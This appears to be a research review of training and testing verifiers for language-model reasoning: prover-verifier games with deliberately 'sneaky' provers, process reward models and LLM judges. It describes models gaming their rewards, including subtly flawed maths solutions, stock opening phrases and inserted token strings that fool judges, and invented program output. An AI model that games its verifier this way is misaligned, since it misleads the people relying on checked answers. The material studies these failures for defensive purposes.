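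When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers became accurate, but their solutions were still hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this is because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model very similar to itself. The solutions may also have been hard to read because a large verifier can follow, or even work out for itself, a solution that would confuse a small one, so its scores put less pressure on the prover to write clearly.

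Neither explanation has direct support. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of earlier provers' solutions at only one verifier size, and they say poor settings could explain the failures at both ends of the size range. But the convincingness-only version showed a similar pattern. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size gained the most from its rounds, while smaller ones and one of equal size gained less.

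### How the flaws changed

The solutions that fooled the verifier changed over the rounds. In a round-0 example, John spends three hours on three exams. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, so the third takes 45 minutes. The sneaky prover added 45 and 90 to get 110, turned three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. An early solution from round 1 contains almost no calculation. Instead, the prover discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about the seller's relatives.

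In a late solution from round 3, the sneaky prover calculates what each of two people pays for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon and $50 a gallon. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and got $100 per person instead of $75. Every other step follows correctly from that division. The solution that gave the age of Shawna's father as 75 also came from round 3.

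Kirchner and colleagues measured this change by having GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The lowest-rated portion of a solution stayed very poor in every round, but the average rating rose, which suggests that the flaws were shrinking to a single place in an otherwise sound solution.

However, longer solutions could also raise the average rating, even if the flaw were no more subtle. If one portion in four is invalid and the rest are perfect, the average is 0.75, and if one in ten is invalid, it is 0.9. The low minimum means that GPT-4 could still find a bad portion, so "subtle" here means hard for a far smaller model to detect. Time-limited people also judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, although this result comes from the pilot study, which had design flaws.

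Another solution from round 3 contained obvious errors but still scored highly with a verifier that had already been through several rounds of training against deliberate mistakes. The problem was to find how many trees Bart must cut down if he burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February and each tree gives 75 logs. The right answer is 8. The sneaky prover gave November 11 days, left out December and January, and computed 28 − 11 as 14. It then multiplied 14 by 5 to get 70 logs and divided 70 by 75 to get 16.67, which it rounded up to 17 trees. A calculator would have caught the errors in the subtraction and the division.

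This example makes it harder to say what the verifier learned. If it had been checking arithmetic, the prover should have had trouble getting 28 − 11 = 14 past it. It may instead have learned to reject patterns in earlier provers' solutions that the firewood solution may have avoided. One example isn't enough to tell, and Kirchner and colleagues didn't test which cues the verifier used.

They also propose using the sneaky prover to generate plausible but flawed solutions for training critique models, which learn to point out errors in other models' work.

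### Tuning and labels

The way Kirchner and colleagues chose their settings weakens the evidence that robustness grows from round to round. The setting they tuned most was the share of solutions that each earlier round contributes to the verifier's training, and they chose it according to whether robustness increased across rounds. They tuned it with the main reward and verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, so the increase at that size is partly a result of the selection. The result for verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size is more convincing because they reused the setting without adjusting it. They also reused it for the correctness-gated reward, which may have put that version at a disadvantage.

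Grade-school word problems are also easy, and their solutions follow a fairly standard form. The original prover already did well on them, partly because its extra training had included some GSM8K training problems. Kirchner and colleagues saw similar dynamics when they repeated the training with a model that had no maths-specific training, so the head start does not seem to explain the result. They wanted to extend the method to harder mathematics, code and human preferences, but ran no experiments on these.

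A more basic limit is that the method needs labels to train the verifier, reward the provers, balance the collection of solutions, and determine whether an attack has succeeded. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the verifier learns to rank the correct solution below an incorrect one that matches the stored answer. The sneaky prover earns reward for the correct solution, and the helpful prover loses reward for it. Kirchner and colleagues concede that some of the ChatGPT-generated problems may have wrong labels. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on the generated data did not differ significantly in test accuracy from verifiers trained on the original problems.

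The labels cover only the final answer, so even if they were perfect, the solution that makes Shawna 15 and still reaches 45 would count as correct. The verifier is trained to rank it above any solution with a different final answer. Under the main reward, a sneaky prover that wrote it would lose reward if the verifier scored it above average, so training pushes the prover away from right answers with bad reasoning. The attack results therefore all concern wrong final answers and don't measure resistance to bad reasoning that reaches the right one.

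The tasks where people most need help often have no trusted answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest two ways to train verifiers for such tasks. One is to train on many labelled subjects, which might help the verifier generalise to unlabelled ones, but they couldn't test this because they used a single dataset. The other is to train on signals that need no labels, such as whether several solutions agree or whether a solution is convincing. Both signals are risky in an adversarial game. If most of a model's solutions shared a mistake, the mistake would be treated as correct because they agreed. If convincingness replaced the label, a solution that fooled the verifier would count as correct, and the verifier would never learn to reject it.

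Checkability training needs a written justification, and some judgements don't come with one. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which is easy for most people but very hard to explain in words.

### A reproduction and later variants

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reproduces checkability training with open models, as a baseline for its own method. The prover is Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the verifier is Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion. Each trained on 8,000 problems. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall in each round, and it ended far below that of a model trained only to be correct. By round 4, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's verifier score within eight passes through the data, and the researchers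 stopped there.

The reproduction supports the claim that the game gets harder for the sneaky prover, even with different models and a different training algorithm. The researchers also changed the method by giving the sneaky prover the correct answer to avoid, because training was otherwise too slow. Their other changes were to rescale the scores in each batch and compute the loss separately for each solution.

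The stall in round 4 may have happened because the verifier had become robust, or because the prover had too little capacity to find its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning changed only a very small add-on to the prover's weights (a rank-1 LoRA). The two roles also still shared a single model, and the researchers didn't attack the finished verifier with a separate sneaky prover, the test Kirchner and colleagues introduced to deal with this problem.

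Checkability training keeps the prover and verifier as separate models with partly opposed rewards. *V_1* (2026) trains one model to do both jobs. The model writes several solutions to a problem, then compares them in pairs and scores each from 1 to 10. The training rewards both correct solutions and accurate scores. This creates a new way to cheat. If the model also earns reward for judging pairs in which both solutions are wrong, it can write empty or absurd solutions and accurately give them very low scores. *V_1* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution, which again requires labels.

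A prover in checkability training can't benefit from this trick, because it gets no reward when the verifier recognises a bad solution. Separate models with opposed rewards therefore help with stability as well as robustness. A single model is more efficient, though, because it can learn both skills from the same solutions.

Later work on harder subjects has mostly measured verifiers without training a prover to fool them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models progressively longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and records how often they then reach the right answer. It covers 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. The best open models scored relatively poorly on how efficient their reasoning was and how much it helped weaker models, so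 strong reasoning on harder problems is evidently not easy for weaker models to use by default. The experiment used honest reasoning, so it does not measure how well a weaker model would reject a misleading solution.

The test of misleading answers in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses an opponent, in a harder subject than school maths. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, knew the right answer to each science question and could exchange messages with the verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds. Haiku still rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers. Sonnet had not been trained against Haiku, so in OpenAI's terms this is an attack at step zero. The attacks on OpenAI's verifiers measured how quickly the rejection rate falls as the prover is trained, which a test using only prompts can't measure.

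*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) gives the helpful and misleading roles to a critic instead of the solver. After the solver answers a maths problem, a helpful critic points out the error if the solution is wrong. If the solution is right, a misleading critic invents an error and tries to make the solver change its answer. The solver earns reward for keeping a correct answer or repairing a wrong one, and reinforcement learning trains all the players together.

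The critic game trains the verifier to withstand false objections to correct solutions, which OpenAI's checkability training leaves out because none of its players earns reward for getting a correct solution rejected. A verifier that faced both kinds of opponent would need to resist both bad solutions and bad objections. The critic game still depends on labels, because the stored answer determines which critic appears.

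*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) addresses the weakness of labelling only the final answer by training a process reward model, a verifier that judges each step of a solution. Such a verifier could reject a solution at the step that makes Shawna 15, whether or not the final answer is 45. Its opponent, the generator, alters correct steps to make them wrong and tries to get the verifier to accept them. But an altered step may still be correct, so training needs a true label for every step the generator writes. School maths problems come with a stored final answer, but rarely with labels for each step.

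## Step-by-step verifiers: do they check reasoning or style?

A verifier can lower its training loss with any feature that differs between correct and incorrect solutions, and the validity of each step is rarely the easiest to learn. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether their verifier's training data contained a feature that was easier to learn than correctness, but they didn't test which features the verifier used.

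The prover was saved every 400 training steps, and for each saved copy a very small classifier was trained to tell whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means guessing. In the first round of checkability training the AUC came close to 1 by the end, and in the last round it stayed near 0.5 throughout. A classifier that small is unlikely to follow a calculation, so in the first round it probably sorted the solutions by surface features such as wording or layout.

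After round 0, the verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and most of the helpful ones are correct while most of the sneaky ones are wrong. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong, and that helpful solutions always begin by restating the question while sneaky ones never do. A verifier that looks only for the restatement is right 95% of the time without reading any arithmetic. This shortcut fails on only 5% of solutions, so training does little to correct it. A new sneaky prover can then fool the verifier by restating the question. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions doesn't prevent this, because the numbers would have to be equal within each role, and a well-trained sneaky prover writes few correct solutions.

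Kirchner and colleagues hypothesise that solutions this easy to sort don't make the verifier more robust. The two roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training under the correctness-gated reward, the version in which robustness did not grow steadily. That fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from comparing two reward formulas that also differ in other ways.

An AUC near 0.5 means the data no longer contains the easy shortcut. It doesn't show that the verifier checks steps, since a cue too subtle for a tiny classifier could remain. In later rounds the sneaky prover took longer to start writing wrong solutions, so the AUC may also be near 0.5 because both roles were writing correct solutions for much of the last round.

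### Scoring each step

Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, should be less influenced by style. But they need a label for every step, and people sometimes label steps incorrectly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of step labels, are wrong.

Developers can also generate step labels automatically, as in Math-Shepherd, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers. Usually, a model finishes a partial solution several times, and the latest step is labeled by how often the model reaches the stored answer. The label measures how likely the step is to lead to that answer, not whether the step is valid. If a model often follows "Shawna is 15" with a second mistake that brings it back to the stored answer of 45, the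 wrong step gets a good label.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, so they used its score at the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is designed to detect the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

They first used GPT-4o to edit existing solutions, either rewording a solution without changing its reasoning or introducing a fault, for instance by pairing the solution with a different question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of each model.

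| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changes either model's scores, as it should for a verifier that checks reasoning. The other rows are less reassuring. The Qwen model's scores change a lot when the question's numbers contradict the solution's, but hardly at all when there is no question. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question should make it worthless, yet this lowers the score by less than a third of a point on average.

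Some of this evidence is weak. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions and Qwen mostly doesn't, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Their example of an unfounded assumption, that two numbers are both greater than 20, doesn't change the rest of the calculation, so a verifier that ignored it would not be making a serious mistake.

### The rephrasing test

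Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Its only reward was the score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%.

To find out what had earned the higher scores, they ran the trained model on problems from the 2025 competition and had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. If better reasoning had earned the reward, rewording should have made little difference. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's scored 0.641, and the reworded ones scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

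(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

Almost every answer was wrong, so nearly all of the gain was undeserved, and 43% of it depended on the particular wording. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, which they describe as elaborate but flawed, so that share is not evidence of better reasoning.

They don't report how rewording affected the untrained model's solutions to the same problems, so the test lacks a control. Rewording alone probably doesn't explain the drop, though, because the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model lost only 0.02 when they reworded ordinary solutions. That small loss made Skywork's scoring look almost insensitive to style, but it didn't predict the result of reinforcement learning, which still produced a style that Skywork overvalued.

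Gupta and Joshi cite the 43% as evidence that process reward models in general reward surface form over logical validity. But the figure comes from one small reward model paired with one small policy, on problems the policy could almost never solve. A policy that rarely earns reward by solving problems correctly can learn little except how to raise its score from the verifier, so the figure might be lower for a stronger model on easier problems.

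The Qwen process reward model failed differently. Within 100 training steps, the policy was earning a perfect score by writing the same sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its accuracy fell to zero. The sentence contains no error, so a verifier that looks for the first wrong step has nothing to reject. The problem was that the verifier didn't require progress, which had little to do with style.

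The same Qwen model had withstood a different attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of 100 tokens (word-pieces) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the string lowered Qwen's average score from 0.287 to 0.245. It raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.305 to 0.924, using mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377. Eight solutions are too few for precise comparisons, but Qwen's case shows that a verifier can resist inserted text and still be vulnerable to a policy trained on its scores.

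Gupta and Joshi describe another study, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a process reward model's score as the reward for whole solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. This drop did not occur when the researchers used the process reward model only if every sampled solution had the wrong final answer. The survey also describes a verifier without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. A stronger prover's mistakes may therefore be harder to catch even before anyone trains it to hide them.

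### Right verdicts, incoherent reasons

Language models can also act as step-by-step verifiers by explaining in words what is wrong with a solution. Their explanations give some evidence of whether a correct verdict came from checking the reasoning. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), one copy of the language model Qwen3-8B solved hard problems and another judged the solutions and gave feedback. The solver then revised its work, for up to 20 rounds.

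One of their problems concerns a watch that loses 2½ minutes a day. The watch is right at 1 p.m. on 15 March, and the solver has to find how many minutes to add when it shows 9 a.m. on 21 March. The watch has then counted 140 hours, and the solver calculated the loss over that time as 14 7/12 minutes. But the watch is slow, so slightly more than 140 hours have really passed, and the right correction is 14 14/23 minutes, about a second and a half more.

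The verifier correctly rejected the solution. In its feedback, it first marked the figure of 140 hours as wrong, then recalculated the elapsed time as 140 hours and marked that as correct. It then approved the other steps and concluded that the final answer was right. A test that records only verdicts would count this as a success.

Such successes are easy to achieve on hard problems. Wu and Raghunathan put a problem in their hardest group if Qwen3-8B failed it in all 32 attempts. A verifier that rejected everything would be right about nearly every first attempt in that group, whatever reasons it gave.

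They argue that final-answer labels can teach a verifier to recognise that a solution is wrong but not to find the flaw. They therefore gave one copy of the verifier a reference solution, letting it find errors by comparison. A second copy learned to produce the same feedback without the reference, and also earned reward for correct verdicts. On problems that the solver originally got right less than 20% of the time, its final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly.

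To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the verdicts, they also ran the loop with perfect verdicts. Even the untrained verifier's unreliable feedback raised the solver's success by 5.2 percentage points compared with only telling it that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2.

The trained verifier was not always coherent either. Its feedback on the watch problem also marked 140 hours as wrong before arriving at 140 hours itself. The feedback came close to identifying the real error by suggesting a correction based on the actual elapsed time, but then attributed the mistake to using hours instead of days. Wu and Raghunathan print three examples of contradictory feedback and don't measure how common it is. Their solver's goal was also to answer correctly, so the gains don't show how the verifier would perform against a prover trained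 to mislead it.

### What final-answer labels can and cannot teach

Training on verdicts alone can improve a model's judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models only to judge their own answers to mathematics problems, using stored final answers to supply the labels. On solutions by a different model, judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the smallest model, from 59.8% to 65.7% for the middle one and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the largest.

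A verifier that had only learned the quirks of its own wrong answers should have gained less on another model's solutions. The verifiers could still have improved without learning to check steps, by solving the problem again and comparing answers. The results partly support this explanation, because training the models only to judge made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve. But training them only to solve problems did not reliably improve their judging. The smallest model gained 0.4 points, the middle one lost 4.6 and the largest gained 4.4.

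Re-solving protects a verifier from a persuasive style only on problems it can solve. Chen and colleagues discarded training problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, so their verifiers had little practice on problems where re-solving would fail.

A final-answer label doesn't identify the faulty step in a wrong solution. Training on these labels also rewards the verifier for accepting solutions whose mistakes cancel out, such as the one that makes Shawna 15 and still reaches the correct answer, 45. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether accepting such a solution counts as a false acceptance depends on what the designer wants to reward.

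Training can make such lucky or empty successes routine. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the output gives the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker accepted these outputs, although none contained the reasoning the task was meant to elicit.

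### Accepting bad steps or rejecting good ones

Learning theory can establish how many mistakes a step verifier has to make before it becomes reliable, given some strong assumptions. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with a human expert. Solutions arrive one at a time. For each, the learner names the first faulty step or declares every step correct, and the expert then gives the correct answer. The learner makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late, because it has accepted a faulty step, and a completeness mistake if it names one too early, because it has rejected a correct step.

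If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes.

A learner that must never accept a bad step can make far more mistakes than one that may accept a single bad step. Suppose there are 100 kinds of step, exactly one is invalid, and each candidate verifier rejects a different kind. The first learner has to reject each kind the first time it appears, because that kind might be the invalid one, so it can wrongly reject 99 good steps before it knows which kind is invalid. The second learner can accept every step until the expert corrects it, and that one mistake identifies the invalid kind.

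Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. For a million candidates, their bound on the total number of mistakes is as follows.

| Bad steps the learner may accept | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |

These limits hold for any sequence of solutions, including one from a generator that adapts to the verifier's decisions, so they are more relevant to misleading solutions than accuracy on a fixed test set.

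Accepting a bad step does more harm than rejecting a good one, because the generator can retry a rejected step, but an accepted bad step corrupts everything after it. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of writing each of ten steps correctly. On its own, it completes a correct solution about once in a thousand attempts. If a verifier accepts 90% of good steps and 5% of bad ones, and the generator retries until a step passes, about 58% of the finished solutions are correct. A stricter verifier that accepts only half of the good steps but 0.5% of the bad ones raises this to about 90%, but the generator needs about four attempts per step instead of two.

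Balcan and colleagues also show that a verifier may need to learn from the consequences of its own decisions. They compare their learner with one that only studies recordings of an expert verifier working with the generator. In their construction, wrongly rejecting a step sends the generator down a path that contains a bad step and almost never appears in the expert's recordings. Checkability training has a similar rationale, since each new verifier trains on solutions that provers wrote in response to earlier verifiers.

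The guarantees depend on assumptions that a neural network may not satisfy. Either an expert must locate the first error in each solution, or someone must supply a small set of correct solutions to each problem that can stand in for the expert. One of the candidates must be perfect, and each step must be checkable from the question and the preceding steps alone. Even if these assumptions hold, the basic definition of a valid step doesn't require progress, so a verifier could meet it and still accept the empty opening sentence that the Qwen reward model scored so highly. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their results on improving generators rely on an expert who also checks for progress.

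Formal proofs come closest to meeting these conditions. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel tests every step by fixed rules, so wording cannot affect the result. But the kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. An audit of five collections of formal problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 defects, including statements that are trivially true and others that cannot be proved. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that translates a model's answers into Lean before trying to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

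## Language-model judges used as the training reward

Lean cannot directly check answers written in ordinary prose, so developers often use a language-model judge's verdicts on them as the training reward. The judge usually has a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response matches it. The model being trained is a prover, since it learns to get its responses accepted. It isn't told to mislead, as OpenAI's sneaky prover was, but it gets the same reward for a wrong response that the judge accepts as for a correct one.

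In the usual procedure, the prover writes several responses to the same problem, and the judge gives each a 1 or a 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, often divides by the group's spread, and makes responses with a positive result more probable. Suppose one of four responses is correct, and the judge accepts it and one wrong response. The average is 0.5, so both accepted responses get +0.5, and training reinforces them equally. If the judge accepts all four, every response gets zero and the prover learns nothing from that problem.

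### Random errors and J

The damage from a false acceptance depends mostly on whether the prover can cause it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the problem or the response, such as its format or a particular word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the prover can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

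Some systematic errors are not exploitable. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run whose code tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by more than eight points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

For random errors, a single number predicts a good deal:

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

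Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

This judge accepts a correct answer 83.8% of the time and a wrong one 33.6% of the time, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.50. If the prover solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, its average reward is 0.25 × 0.838 + 0.75 × 0.336 ≈ 0.46. A correct answer then earns about 0.38 more than the average, compared with 0.75 more under a perfect verifier. The judge's errors therefore halve the learning signal, matching the J of 0.50. False acceptances raise every response's expected reward by the same 0.336, and subtracting the average removes that part. The halving is exact only if rewards are not also divided by the group's spread, which changes the factor somewhat.

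Training should therefore still improve the model while J is positive, but more slowly. At zero, correct answers receive no more reward than wrong ones, and below zero, wrong answers receive more. Experiments largely support this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, J was zero and the model did not learn.

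J does not fully predict the effects of even random errors. In the same experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. The type of error also matters. At a J of 0.3, a model learning to write code scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. A fixed training budget, or a penalty for drifting from the original model, can also turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss of performance.

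### Errors the prover can learn to trigger

A measured J applies only to the prover's current responses, and training changes those responses. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it accepts anything containing a certain phrase, and the prover uses that phrase in one response in a thousand. J is then about 0.999. If the prover solves 20% of its problems, responses with the phrase always earn a reward, while the rest earn one only a fifth of the time. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and once every response contains it, the judge accepts every wrong answer and J is zero.

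Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can always check correctly. They started with that program as the verifier and added one fault at a time. They trained two models, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo3 (7 billion), for 500 steps against each faulty verifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3 | OLMo3 |
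|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
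| Accepts anything with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen3's score by at most a few points. Systematic false rejections had a similarly small effect because the model could learn to avoid the rejected format. Egashira and colleagues describe these runs as delayed, though OLMo3 was still 13.5 points short after 500 steps when half of its correct answers were rejected at random. Exploitable false acceptances did far more damage, and with the programming word as the trigger, both models ended up much worse than before training.

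Both words are equally easy to type, so the difference must come from the rest of the response. The models changed their usual solutions rather than only inserting the rewarded word. With the polite word, they opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. With the programming word, they wrote a short program, never ran it, and made up its output. One response gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

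To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage. They score responses with the exact verifier, subtract each group's average, divide by the group's spread, then average the results over the responses that contain the phrase. A positive value means responses with the phrase are right more often than the others. They trained OLMo3 against dozens of verifiers, each of which accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

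| Conditional advantage of the phrase | Share of responses containing it before training | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The last two phrases tend to appear in almost equally bad responses, but only one harmed the model. The rarer phrase faded because correct answers without it also earned rewards. The more common phrase took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Phrases that tend to appear in correct answers survived training either way. Accuracy then stalled because the verifier accepted nearly everything, which made the rewards within each group equal.

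A verifier's initial error rate would not have been enough to predict these results. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted nearly correct answers and halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors but led to worse models, particularly with OLMo3, apparently because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. Another verifier rejected every response in English, so its false-rejection rate began close to 1 and its J close to zero. Qwen3 switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums, later than it would have with an exact verifier, although a J that low should have prevented learning.

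The same fault can ruin training for one prover and be harmless to another. When training started from a version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions, the programming word had no effect because the model never used it. The trigger also has to work reliably to do this damage. When the verifier accepted responses with the programming word only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it.

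When an exact verifier was used on one training step in ten, runs that would otherwise have stalled were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. By that point the faulty verifier accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier.

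These faults are artificial, and the task is easy. The patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But a real judge can have many faults at once, and nobody knows in advance which phrases trigger them.

### A judge that accepted a stock phrase

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) accidentally trained a model to fool its judge, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter language model, which saw the question, the response and the reference answer. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs had become a single stock phrase, and the judge kept accepting them.

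On 500 ordinary responses, the judge agreed closely with human markers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet it accepted the stock phrase on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on which of five test sets they came from. A prover that solved half of its problems would have received more reward by sending the phrase every time. Collapse is still not certain, since in a similar experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

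Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses with no content, such as bare punctuation or the opening of a solution, on a dozen judges. Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Larger judges were not always more resistant, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 66.8% and the 7-billion-parameter version 12.6%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

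Hiding the question from the judge helped much more in mathematics than on open-domain questions. When the large Qwen judge saw only the response and the reference answer, its rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. One possible reason is that a judge shown the question works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and then marks the response correct. On open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

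Their main fix was to retrain the judge. They started with 160,000 responses that a larger model had marked right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

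The smaller retrained judge accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one response on any one test set. For the larger judge, the figures were 0.8% and 5.4%. All of these acceptances were on general questions, none on the three mathematics sets. Retraining did not worsen ordinary judging. The smaller judge's agreement with human markers was 0.90, although the markers were five of the researchers.

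The additional examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 responses, accepted 1.1% of the empty responses on average and 11.5% at worst. Most of the drop from 12.6% therefore came from ordinary training in judging, and adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining false acceptances.

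At these rates, a prover that solves 20% of its problems now gets more reward by attempting them than by sending an empty response, which the judge accepts 5% of the time. But Zhao and colleagues report no training run in which a prover learned from the retrained judge's verdicts, and Gupta and Joshi classify the repair as tested only offline. The ten test responses also closely resemble the retraining examples, since neither set contains solutions, so the results may not carry over to full wrong solutions written to persuade. Zhao and colleagues leave open how the judge handles misleading cues at the end of a response, such as a claim to have checked the work.

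Gupta and Joshi describe another repaired judge, and this one was used in training a prover. Its developers fine-tuned it on responses that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search against the repaired judges still found responses that they accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The prover in those runs had not found these responses, but another prover or a longer run might.

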